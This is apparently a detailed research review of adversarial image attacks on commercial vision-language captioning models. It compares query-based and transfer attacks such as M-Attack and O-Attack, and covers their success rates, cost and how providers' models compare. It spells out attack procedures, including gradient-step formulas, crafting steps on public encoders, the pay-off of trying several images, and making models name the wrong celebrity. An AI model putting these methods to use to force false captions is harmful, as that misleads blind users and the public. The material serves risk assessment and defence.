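The typical number is probably closer to the upper end. The published algorithm checks for success only after all 100 updates to a patch, so even the quickest attack would use about 20,000 queries. One patch was also rarely enough. When Ai and colleagues allowed only one, the average similarity for captions stayed between 0.63 and 0.67, well short of 0.8.

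Their timings don't settle how many queries an attack needs. They report that the model takes 0.1 seconds to answer a query, so 20,000 queries one after the other would take more than half an hour. But they report that a complete attack takes 3 to 10 seconds in one place and 2.4 minutes in another. At 0.1 seconds each, about 100 queries would fit in 10 seconds and about 1,400 in 2.4 minutes.

So 150 can't be the number of pictures submitted with the published settings. They may have counted something else, such as updates, or run that comparison with much smaller settings. The similarity scores may still be right, and so may the finding that noise over the whole picture needs about twice as many queries as patches do, if they counted both the same way. But a provider shouldn't conclude from this work that 150 queries are enough to force a caption.

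### Why labels need far fewer queries

Attacks on image labelling services can plausibly succeed with very few queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four commercial labelling services in January 2026 that needed about 10 to 20 queries per photo in most tests. The attacks used only the top label, without its confidence score.

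Their program raises or lowers every colour value by the same amount. It starts with an amount large enough to change the label, then looks for patterns of ups and downs that keep the label wrong with a smaller amount, and stops when the change is within the budget. Most of the saving in queries comes from a good first pattern. The program starts with blocky patterns rather than pure noise. It builds them, without using any queries, from the frequencies that vary most in the photo, because classifiers tend to be sensitive to the same frequencies. Later, it flips groups of neighbouring values together, so it has far fewer choices to test.

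The table shows the results for the version that chooses its block size automatically. Success means the top label changed, and the query counts are averages over the successful attacks.

| Service | Success, maximum change of 13 levels | Queries | Success, maximum change of 26 levels | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 100% | 20 | 100% | 16 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 100% | 19 | 100% | 16 |
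| Tencent | 75% | 20 | 97% | 16 |
| Baidu | 90% | 20 | 99% | 16 |

In 2019, Guo and colleagues listed label-only attacks on a standard classifier, ResNet-50, that averaged between 30,000 and 123,000 queries. Seven years later, Liu and colleagues reached 97.5% success on the same type of classifier with an average of 131 queries. Part of this drop comes from a looser limit, which allows a total change to the image (measured as Euclidean distance) about three times as large as the older attacks produced, but the improvement is still large.

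The reduction in queries doesn't carry over directly to captions. In these tests, each query answers a yes-or-no question, whether the label is still right, and any other label counts as a success, even another breed of dog. An attacker who wants a particular sentence rarely gets such a clear answer from a query. An attacker who wants any false caption is closer to the label attacker's situation and might get some of the same reduction. But this attacker would need a way to tell false captions from harmless rewording, a problem that AICAttack leaves unsolved.

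### Asking the model which picture is better

An attacker can also get information from a general vision-language model by asking it questions. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues used the model's answers to guide the search. They first asked how confident the model was, on a scale from 1 to 100, that a picture contained a dog. This failed because an open model they examined answered 0, 5 or 95 almost every time, so small improvements didn't show.

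Asking the model to compare two pictures worked better. The program changes a random square in the picture, sends the model the old and new versions together, and asks whether the second is less likely to contain a dog. The program keeps the change if the answer is yes. The comparison gives the attacker some information even when both pictures would get the same caption.

With up to 1,000 queries and a maximum change of 32 grey levels, the method made GPT-5 mini deny that the original object was present in 35.1% of 57 photos. The rate was 26.3% for Claude Opus 4 and 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The attack nearly always failed on the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only because that model couldn't compare the pictures and kept choosing the first one. Within two families of open models, the larger versions were easier to attack.

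This method needs a service that accepts two pictures and a free-form question. Providers sell that kind of access to developers, but the "Describe image" command in a screen reader allows neither. Success meant a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about one object, so these figures don't measure how often the models would have written a false description.

### What changes on a live service

Most of the caption attacks ran on open models on the researchers' own computers, where the same picture always goes through the same steps and nobody limits the number of attempts. A live service differs in several ways.

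A live service may give the same picture different captions, because many vision-language models choose their words partly at random. A search such as Ask, Attend, Attack could then keep an altered copy because of one chance high-scoring caption and build on it for many generations. The attacker can submit every copy several times and average the scores, but three submissions per copy would raise 1,900 queries to 5,700. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest taking a majority vote over several queries for their comparisons, though they didn't test it.

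Services also resize and compress pictures. Shrinking a large photo blends neighbouring pixels, which can wipe out a fine pattern. This is only a limited obstacle to query attacks, because the service processes every test image the same way before returning text, so the search keeps only changes that survive the processing. The attacks on the commercial labelling services succeeded even though the attackers didn't know how those services prepared their images, and Ai and colleagues found that JPEG compression weakened HardPatch without stopping it.

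An attack is harder if the attacker develops the image through a provider's developer access and then posts it on a social network, which crops and compresses it before it reaches a captioner. The image must then work in many versions, which takes far more queries. Ilyas and colleagues made ten images that kept a chosen label when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. These took an average of 3.78 million queries each, about 150 times as many as their ordinary images, even though the maximum change allowed was twice as large.

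Longer text can make an attack harder in one way and easier in another. Older captioners write about ten words, so one wrong noun changes the similarity score a lot. A recent vision-language model may write a paragraph, in which a new object in one sentence hardly affects the overall score. But a paragraph also changes more readily than a short caption, so fewer queries would return exactly the same text. If the service accepts instructions, the attacker can ask for one short sentence. If it only offers a button that always produces a long description, the attacker would have to score each sentence separately. None of the query studies discussed here measures how the number of queries grows with the length of the text.

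Commercial services also restrict how fast a customer can send queries, as Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in 2017, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits or high prices would be a problem for HardPatch. The effect depends on how the attacker reaches the model. Someone who has to open a picture and press a button for each caption, at ten seconds a time, would need more than five hours for 1,900 queries. A program with developer access could send the same number much faster, but the model sold to developers may differ from the one behind the button or come with different instructions. An attacker can also lose the work overnight if the provider replaces the model.

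### What the queries cost

The price of 1,900 queries is a weak deterrent. Google Cloud Vision charged $1.50 per 1,000 images when Guo and colleagues tested it in 2019, so one adversarial image would cost $2.85. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) attacked GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated that 121 queries cost between 15 and 21 cents, depending on the model. At those rates, 1,900 queries would cost about $2.40 to $3.35.

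The real price depends on the size of the picture and the length of the answer, since providers of vision-language models usually charge for the amount of input and output. Repeating the search also adds up:

| Scenario | Queries | Cost at the 2026 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage of Ask, Attend, Attack, one run | 1,900 | $2.40–3.35 |
| The same, with three submissions per copy | 5,700 | $7–10 |
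| The same, best of ten single-submission runs | 19,000 | $24–33 |
| HardPatch, four patches with all updates | 80,000 | $102–141 |

Someone with a grudge against a company could afford even the highest of these sums. In 2019, Guo and colleagues left most rival attacks out of their Google test because they might have cost up to $150 per image. Researchers need hundreds of images for a reliable average, but an attacker may need only one. A provider therefore gets more protection from checking the number and pattern of queries than from the price.

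### How much of this researchers have tested on commercial models

Ai and colleagues tried HardPatch on two commercial models, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, with photos from ImageNet. The average similarity to the target was 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5, both below the 0.8 that their program requires for success. They don't report the number of photos, the share of successful attacks or the number of queries used on these two models. Both companies have since released newer models.

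A more recent test by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy is much less favourable to query attacks. In October 2026 they reran the attack by Zhao and colleagues, which starts with an image crafted on a public encoder and adjusts it using the text the service returns. They used 100 pairs of pictures, each with one to alter and one showing the desired content, and limited changes to 16 grey levels. An attack counted as successful if the service's descriptions of the altered picture and the desired one scored at least 0.3 out of 1 for similarity. The success rate was 3% on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without queries, the same starting images succeeded 4%, 1% and 3% of the time, so the returned text gave no measurable help.

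Two things limit what we can conclude from this failure. The attack used at most a few hundred queries per image, far fewer than the 1,900 or more behind the best results on open captioners. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also ran it for comparison with their own method, and researchers seldom tune a competing attack as carefully as their own. The result shows that a short search from a poor starting image has little success on these models. A search with thousands of queries, a looser budget and words that the service already tends to use might do better, but none of the tests described here tried that on a commercial captioning service.

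Their own attack did far better with 121 queries per image. It uses these queries to find which regions of the picture matter most, by covering parts of it and checking how the service's answers change. The altered image is built on public models, which requires no queries to the service, whereas the query attacks build it step by step from the service's answers.

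## Why do images crafted on public models fool commercial services, and how often?

An attacker can build an adversarial image using only public image encoders, then submit it to a service they have never queried. This often works, probably because the encoders inside commercial models respond to images much as the public ones do. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) made Microsoft's captioning service name an incorrect object of their choosing for 42% of their images, and Google's for 45%. Other published success rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the attack, the model and the study's definition of success.

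### Pulling one picture towards another

Suppose the attacker has a photo of a cake and wants the service to describe a dog. They find a photo of a dog, the target image, and a program then does the following:

1. It runs both photos through a public encoder and compares the two embeddings.
2. It calculates, for each colour value in the cake photo, whether raising or lowering it would bring the cake's embedding closer to the dog's.
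3. It moves every colour value a little in the helpful direction.
4. It pulls back any value that has moved further from the original than the budget allows.
5. It repeats these steps a few hundred times.

The cake photo still looks like a cake, but the public encoder now gives it an embedding close to that of the dog photo. If the service's own encoder does the same, the text decoder produces a caption about a dog.

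With CLIP, the target can also be text, but Zhao, Pang and colleagues found in 2023 that a picture usually works better. The attack in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of target. It still succeeded 75% of the time without the text, but only 27% without the picture.

The attack that most later studies build on is M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) presented in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. It searches for the change δ to a photo x that

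maximises (1/m) × Σ cos(fⱼ(crop(x + δ)), fⱼ(crop(t))), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here t is the target image, f₁ to fₘ are the public encoders, and cos is cosine similarity. The program takes 300 steps and draws new random crops at each one. The budget ε limits the change to each colour value, usually to 16 grey levels.

### One step in numbers

Because the encoders are public, the program can calculate the slope for every colour value exactly, instead of estimating it from queries. It averages the slopes over the encoders and looks only at the sign. A positive average raises the value by one level and a negative one lowers it:

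δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(g), −ε, ε)

In this formula, g is the list of average slopes and α is the step size, usually one grey level. Clipping returns the image to the permitted range, which makes this a *projected* gradient step.

Take three colour values, two encoders and a maximum change of 16. The slopes are invented.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change so far | +5 | −16 | +3 |
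| Slope in encoder A | +0.003 | −0.002 | +0.001 |
| Slope in encoder B | +0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Average slope | +0.002 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Step | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Change before clipping | +6 | −17 | +2 |
| Change after clipping | +6 | −16 | +2 |

The second value has already reached its limit, so it doesn't change. The changes to the other two values raise the similarity by 0.002 in encoder A and by 0.006 in encoder B. With encoder A alone, the program would have raised the third value instead, which would have made the image worse for encoder B.

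Crafting an image takes little time. On one consumer graphics card, M-Attack needed about 22 seconds per image, and slower successors needed four to five minutes.

### Why cropping and several encoders help

The obvious version of this attack compares the whole photo with the whole target on one encoder, and it works very well on that encoder but on almost no other model. Li and colleagues tried it with three different CLIP encoders, and it succeeded on at most 2% of images against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. When they compared versions with and without crops, the one without crops reached the highest similarity on the public encoders but had the lowest success on the commercial models, because its changes to the photo exploited quirks of the public encoders.

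At each step, the program enlarges a random crop covering between 50% and 100% of the photo, and that crop alone has to resemble the target. A pattern that works only at one exact position and scale fails at the next step, so the changes that remain suggest the target's content from many views. Cropping the target as well made little difference.

Using several encoders has a similar effect, because a quirk of one rarely exists in the others. When Li and colleagues cut M-Attack's three encoders to one, success fell by about 40%. They chose encoders that divide the picture into patches of different sizes. Small patches contribute fine detail, and large ones preserve the overall shape.

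Cropping has a drawback, which M-Attack's successor reduces. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues found that the slopes from one crop barely predict the slopes from the next, even where the two overlap. These encoders cut pictures into a fixed grid, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. As a result, M-Attack often undoes in one step part of what it did in the previous one.

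M-Attack-V2 averages the slopes from ten crops at each step. If one crop's slopes have a variance of σ², and the parts peculiar to each crop have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

Averaging over ten unrelated crops cuts the variance to a tenth of its original value. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls only to 19%, and more crops could never bring it below 10%. The new attack also crops the target much less severely, adds two similar pictures as extra targets, and carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. Removing both the averaging and the extra targets cut the success rate on GPT-6 Luna from 58% to 32%.

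### Why an unseen model reads the image the same way

Li and colleagues suggest that all these models, whatever their training data, have to learn to recognise the main objects in a picture, so a change that carries the features of a dog should work on most of them. The perturbations are consistent with this idea. When amplified, successful ones show the outlines of the target's objects, while failed ones look like even noise. Some models describe both pictures. When Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered a photo of a camera so that other models described it as a street scene, Seed 2.0 described a composite of the two. A transferred image may therefore work by faintly overlaying the target's visible features on the original picture.

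Nie and colleagues also measured how consistently different encoders represent the same pictures as similar. They ran 1,000 captioned photos through two CLIP models and two open vision-language models and compared the models' layers. Consistency was strong across the later layers and sometimes highest before the last one, the only layer earlier attacks had used. Their attack, O-Attack, matches the target in several late layers at once. It also switches off random parts of the public encoders while crafting the image, so that the image can't depend on any one part. The measured consistency supports the idea of shared features, though nobody outside the companies can repeat the measurement on a commercial encoder.

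Comparing public encoders gives more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues used M-Attack-V2 to craft images on different pairs of encoders and submitted them to three commercial models. The last pair included an encoder from DINOv2, a public family trained on pictures without captions.

| Public encoders | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
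| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Four CLIP encoders with mixed patches | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Claude 3.7 looked robust until the attack used encoders with large patches. An attacker doesn't need to know why, because a mixture of patch sizes worked on all three models. For a provider, a low success rate may only mean that the researchers picked the wrong public encoders.

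### Why CLIP failed in the earlier test

These results seem to contradict the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, in which images crafted on CLIP hardly changed the output of two open captioners.

The main difference is the method. They had tested the 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues, which matches whole pictures, and it also fails on commercial models:

| | Zeng and colleagues' test | Whole-picture matching, rerun for M-Attack | M-Attack |
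|---|---|---|---|
| Public encoders | CLIP | One CLIP encoder | Three CLIP encoders |
| Random crops | No | No | Yes |
| Models attacked | ViT-GPT2, Show-Attend-Tell | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 |
| Budget | Average of 15 or 25 | Maximum of 16 | Maximum of 16 |
| Result | Almost no change in captions | 0–2% success | 95%, 78% and 29% success |

The second and third columns have the same victims and budget, so neither can explain the jump. The number of encoders explains only part of it. In *DarkLLM* (2026), M-Attack with a single CLIP encoder still succeeded on 65% of images against GPT-4o. O-Attack averaged 60% over six commercial models with one encoder, 81% with three and 82% with four.

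An attack's success may still depend on the victim model. ViT-GPT2 and Show-Attend-Tell are older captioners whose encoders were trained to classify pictures, without the captions used to train CLIP, so they probably have less in common with CLIP than current models do. In Zhao and colleagues' transfer tests, images crafted on one CLIP encoder scored 0.55 on another CLIP encoder but only 0.11 on a mid-sized DINOv2. Wu and colleagues saw a similar gap between open models. Their improved attack succeeded on 73% of images against LLaVA and 81% against BLIP-3, but on 19% against CogVLM, whose encoder differs more from the public ones they used.

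Zeng and colleagues' result holds for whole-picture matching on CLIP, and perhaps for older captioners. It doesn't show that an attacker needs the service's own encoder. None of the newer studies tried M-Attack on the two captioners that Zeng and colleagues tested, which would show how much of the result was due to those captioners.

### Success on dedicated captioning services

In 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues carried out the first well-known test on a commercial system, an attack on Google's chatbot Bard. They used several public encoders to craft the images, varied each picture's frequencies in the process, and looked for changes that stayed effective when slightly disturbed. According to Li and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 22% of images, and Bard refused to answer for another 5%.

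Wu and colleagues used the same technique with eight public encoders and a maximum change of 16 grey levels. They wanted to corrupt the training of image generators, whose developers often caption their training pictures automatically, so they needed captions that named a particular wrong object. They counted an attack as successful only if the caption named the target object, did not name the original one, and fit the target image better than the original by CLIP similarity. This criterion is stricter than most because the first two conditions require exact words.

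| | Microsoft Azure AI | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that met the criterion | 42% | 45% |
| Fit with the target image (1 = as good as the target's own caption) | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Fit with the original image (1 = as good as the original's own caption) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Price per 1,000 captions | $0.60 | $1.50 |

This is the closest published test to the situation of a provider whose product only describes pictures. But it used only the four pairs of objects that had worked best in earlier tests on an open model, so random pairs would probably have done worse. The paper's summary gives a success rate of "over 73%" against the two companies' services, but that figure measures how often an image generator trained on the false captions went wrong. The table gives the captioning rates.

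Wu and colleagues reported the problem to both companies. Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

An attacker usually can't choose the instruction that a captioning service gives its model. Wu and colleagues tried five instructions on the open model CogVLM, from a caption "with as few words as possible" to the most detailed one, and the captions all matched the target about equally well. They had full access to the encoder in that test, but it makes sense that the wording matters little, since the false content is already in the embedding.

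### What a 95% success rate means

M-Attack's main result is a 95% success rate on GPT-4o, measured on 100 images. To judge each attack, the researchers ask the attacked model to describe both the altered image and the target image. A judge model, also GPT-4o here, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success.

For a second measure, people wrote down a few keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o counted how many of them appeared in the description of the altered image.

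| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| At least one keyword | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| At least half the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All keywords | 13% | 11% | 3% |

The same images can therefore count as a 95% or a 13% success. At least 13 of the 95 successes on GPT-4o contained no keywords. The upper rows of the table apply to an attacker who only wants the service to mention a dog, and the last row applies to one who needs a whole scene, with the right object doing the right thing in the right place.

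Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong caption, are scored differently. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) presents DeBias-Attack, which crafts images on the open model ALBEF and counts a success when the caption's CLIP similarity to the picture falls below a threshold. It succeeded 67.7% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o. M-Attack succeeded on Claude 3.5 only 29% of the time, but the two figures don't conflict, because DeBias-Attack needed only a caption that fit the picture poorly enough. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), also untargeted, reports the same kind of CLIP similarity on 1,000 Flickr30k photos but uses a vision-language model to judge success, which should be better at telling a false caption from a vague one.

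Vague captions are common when a targeted attack fails. Among failed attacks with three older methods, 6–21% of GPT-4o's responses contained words such as "blurry" or "abstract", compared with 11–29% for Claude 3.5 and 45–76% for Gemini 2.0. These captions are useless to a blind user, but they are unlikely to embarrass the provider.

### Why one attack gets such different scores

M-Attack appears as a baseline in most later papers, and its results on OpenAI's models vary enormously:

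| Study | Model | Public encoders | Similarity needed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | above 0.3 | 95% |
| *DarkLLM* | GPT-4o | 1 | about 0.4 or less | 65% |
| *DarkLLM* | GPT-5 mini | 1 | about 0.4 or less | 34% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5, low reasoning | 3 | above 0.3 | 98% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 3 | above 0.5 | 29% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | above 0.3 | 40% |

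(The threshold for *DarkLLM* is an estimate from its average similarity scores. If 42% of responses pass and the average over all of them is 0.17, as for M-Attack on Gemini 3 Flash, the threshold can't be much above 0.4.)

The first two rows differ mainly in the number of encoders. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 rows differ in both model and criterion, so readers can't tell from these papers how much OpenAI's models improved in between. The target images also differ. Nie and colleagues took theirs from COCO, whose everyday scenes often contain many objects, and Zhao and colleagues found that neat targets with one central object work better.

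Zhao and colleagues report that FOA-Attack, which extends M-Attack by also matching individual patches, succeeded on 94% of images against GPT-5. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* reports 22.8%. A stricter threshold can't explain this gap. If 94% of the responses had scored above 0.3 for similarity to the target, the average would have been at least 0.28, but the second study reports an average of 0.089. Either its responses were much further from the target or the two studies rated similarity very differently. The second study also presents a rival attack, and existing attacks often do worse when they are tested as baselines for a new one.

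Measured success rates vary even within one paper. In the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 76% of images against GPT-6 Luna. In their tests of step size and budget, apparently with the same settings, it succeeded on 72% and 58%. Each figure comes from 100 image pairs, and both the crops and the model's answers are partly random. A ten-point difference between two attacks in this literature is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless it recurs on many models.

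### How providers' models compare

M-Attack-V2 first appeared in February 2026, and the current version of the paper covers models from the second half of that year. The table gives the success rates at a maximum change of 16 grey levels and a similarity threshold of 0.3, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords | M-Attack-V2 on 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
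| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% | 97% |

OpenAI's models were the hardest to fool and Anthropic's was among the easiest. In early 2025 the order was reversed, with attacks succeeding 95% of the time against GPT-4o and 29% against Claude 3.5. A different judge can't explain the reversal, since a stricter one would have lowered the success rate against Claude as well. Both companies have presumably changed their encoders or how they train them, but the paper doesn't explain how, and the changes can't be inferred from the success rates. A provider that buys a model because it resisted attacks in last year's tests may find that its successor is much easier to fool.

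The stronger attacks also narrow the gap between providers. With two more public models added to its encoders, M-Attack-V2 reached 73–83% on the three GPT-6 models. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on ten leading commercial models of a slightly earlier generation, with the stricter threshold of 0.5:

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 47% | 77% |
| Claude 4.6 | 43% | 76% | 82% |
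| Gemini 3.1 | 38% | 67% | 81% |
| Grok 4.3 | 38% | 80% | 86% |
| Average of ten models | 36% | 66% | 77% |

O-Attack's lowest score among the ten was 62%, on MiMo V2.5. Outside this group, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 resisted the attack better, at 49%. No one has published a test of O-Attack on the GPT-6 models, so their lead over the other providers may not hold against this attack.

More reasoning doesn't protect models much against these attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 96–100% of images against GPT-5, whatever the reasoning effort. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. A model that reasons only in text works from the embedding it receives, so if an altered image has an embedding like that of a dog, the model will mostly reason about dogs. OpenAI's o3 can also zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. It sometimes identified odd-looking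 areas and inspected them, but its answers still followed the target, and the attack succeeded on 98% of images.

### Success falls with the budget

All these tables use a maximum change of 16 grey levels, twice the limit of 8 that Zhao, Pang and colleagues called the most common in the field in 2023. Success drops at smaller budgets, and much faster on some models than on others:

| Maximum change | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
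|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grey levels | 13% | 20% | 20% | 57% |
| 8 grey levels | 44% | 51% | 69% | 98% |
| 16 grey levels | 68% | 64% | 94% | 100% |

These are results for M-Attack-V2 from a separate run, which is why the last row differs from the main comparison.

To test whether people notice the changes, Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 pictures, half of them altered, and asked them to label each as altered or clean. With changes of up to 16 grey levels, people identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected 2% of the clean ones. With changes of up to 8, they identified 27% and wrongly suspected 7%. So people who are looking for changes of up to 16 levels can sometimes see them, but someone scrolling past a photo on a social network has no reason to look, and a blind user can't see the photo at all.

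### Adding queries

Attackers can combine transfer and queries in three ways. The oldest is to refine a crafted image using the text that the model returns. Zhao, Pang and colleagues used this attack in 2023, but the queries did not help when it was rerun on commercial models in October 2026. The starting images in that rerun were poor because they came from whole-picture matching. Refining a good M-Attack-V2 image with queries might work better, but none of the studies discussed here tried it.

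A cheaper way is to leave the image alone and only test it. Wu and colleagues spent five queries per image on this. An attacker can go further and prepare several images, submit each one once, and publish the one that works. At a success rate of 42%, as on Microsoft's service, the chance that at least one of five images succeeds is

1 − 0.58⁵ = 0.93

This assumes that the images succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic if they all have the same target. Even so, the attacker can try a few more images for a fraction of a cent each. The published success rates therefore understate the risk from a patient attacker who needs only one false caption. They are a better guide to the risk from attackers who can't test in advance, for instance because the captioner runs only inside a social network's app.

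The third way is to query the service before crafting the images, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do. They also tried some of their images in the browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, where most people use these models. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog, and an altered image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples and don't give a success rate, but they show that the attack can work through a consumer product as well as through the developer access that most studies use.

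### The newest models

There appears to be no published test of transfer attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. The closest evidence comes from tests of related models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Scores for Claude and GPT models have changed so much since early 2025 that results for one generation are a poor basis for predicting the next. The tests are easy to repeat, though, because the code for O-Attack is public and crafting a set of 100 images takes about seven hours on one graphics card.

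## What can an attacker make a captioning service say?

An attacker with black-box access can usually make a service describe something that isn't in the picture, and can often choose what. Making it name a particular person or give a false verdict on the picture is harder, and controlling the exact wording is harder still. In tests, attackers with full access to an open captioner could put chosen insults in the caption almost every time. No published test appears to show a black-box attacker making a commercial captioning service write a chosen insult.

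### What an ideal attacker could do

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) is the most detailed study of forced outputs. It starts with an imaginary attacker, the "perception oracle", who has complete control over what the model sees. The attacker picks one picture for people and a different one for the model, and sometimes picks the question too. The attacker does not control the answer. The model answers honestly about the picture it receives and follows its usual rules.

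Some goals are easy for this attacker. For example, the attacker can get person A named as person B by showing people a photo of A and giving the model a photo of B.

Other goals are out of reach. For example, no picture will make Grok, xAI's assistant, say that Elon Musk has died when the question is "who died today?", because Grok can check the news. But the attacker can show people a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, give Grok a photo of Musk instead, and ask only "who is it?" Grok will correctly answer "Elon Musk", and anyone who reads that answer next to the headline will conclude that Musk is dead.

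A real adversarial image moves the embedding towards that of the other picture without quite reaching it. If the ideal attacker can't get a certain answer, neither can any attack that works by changing what the model sees. This limits the attacker when a service has a fixed instruction to describe the picture. The attacker can make the service describe a cake as a dog, but can't make it say that a bank is insolvent unless an accurate description of some picture would include those words (a photo of a newspaper front page, for instance).

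The restriction doesn't apply to an attacker with full access, who can search directly for an image that makes any chosen words probable, whether or not they describe anything. It also doesn't apply to images that carry hidden instructions or break a model's safety rules. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found these images transferred unreliably between models, while images that cause misrecognition transferred well. An attacker who relies on transfer is therefore mostly limited to what the ideal attacker could do.

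The study uses a deliberately basic attack. It adjusts a picture over 15,000 steps to bring its embedding closer to a target's on several public CLIP encoders, usually with a maximum change of 8 grey levels. An attacker with a better method could exceed the published success rates.

### Any wrong caption

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built a single pattern that spoils the description of almost any picture it is added to, so an attacker doesn't need a new pattern for each picture. They crafted it using a pool of up to 64 public encoders, limited the change to 12 grey levels, and tested it on four open vision-language models whose encoders were not in the pool.

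On COCO photos, the attack lowered CIDEr, a score that compares a caption with captions written by people, by 29% on MiniGPT-4, 30% on LLaVA, 53% on OpenFlamingo and 64% on BLIP-2. A vaguer caption also lowers the score, so these figures are not the share of captions that were false. The published examples are plainly wrong, though. LLaVA described one unaltered photo as "A river with mountains in the background" and the altered version as "A book cover with a picture of a river and a building". Other altered photos were also described as book or album covers, often with nonsensical titles.

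Commercial models sometimes give vague answers instead. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) shows how models including Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 described altered photos. One description mentions a "slightly textured, almost painterly quality", and another mentions only "blurred figures and organic textures".

### A chosen object or scene

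The best-documented targeted attack replaces one object with another in the caption. Wu and colleagues tested it on Microsoft's and Google's captioning services, where it worked on 42% and 45% of images, respectively. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy have more recent examples from general models. Besides the panda and pizza examples, they altered a photo of a dog so that three commercial models described tools.

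Whole scenes can come through as well, including absurd ones. Huang and colleagues also made patterns that pull any picture towards a sentence. They applied these to photos of city skylines and the northern lights, with the following results:

| Target sentence | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great white shark flying over a bridge | "A shark is flying over a city" | "A city skyline with a shark in the sky" | "A photo of a shark flying over a city" |
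| The Godzilla is swimming in the harbour | "A picture of a monster with a green light behind it" | "A giant monster is in the water with a city in the background" | "Godzilla za wallpaper" |
| I am going to destroy all of your belongings | "A cityscape with a bunch of luggage and bags" | A skyline with "a sign that says i am a petroleum" | "I am of destruction" |

All three captions mention the shark, but not the bridge. None of them contains the threat. A threat doesn't describe anything, so LLaVA's caption mentions luggage, the closest thing that can appear in a picture. We would expect this result from the idealised attacker.

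A transfer attack produced the flying shark, whereas the search by Zeng and colleagues couldn't produce the flying camera. Unlike that search, a transfer attack doesn't need the service to first return a caption close to the target.

### A chosen person

A caption that names the wrong person can do more harm than one that names the wrong animal. Zhang and colleagues tested how often an attacker can choose the name, using photos of ten public figures, including Elon Musk, Beyoncé, Donald Trump and Taylor Swift. They made nine altered copies of each photo, each meant to make a model name a different person from the group. They then asked four models who was in each of the 90 images.

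| Model | Chosen name | Another name or none | Correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54% | 41% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 62% | 16% |

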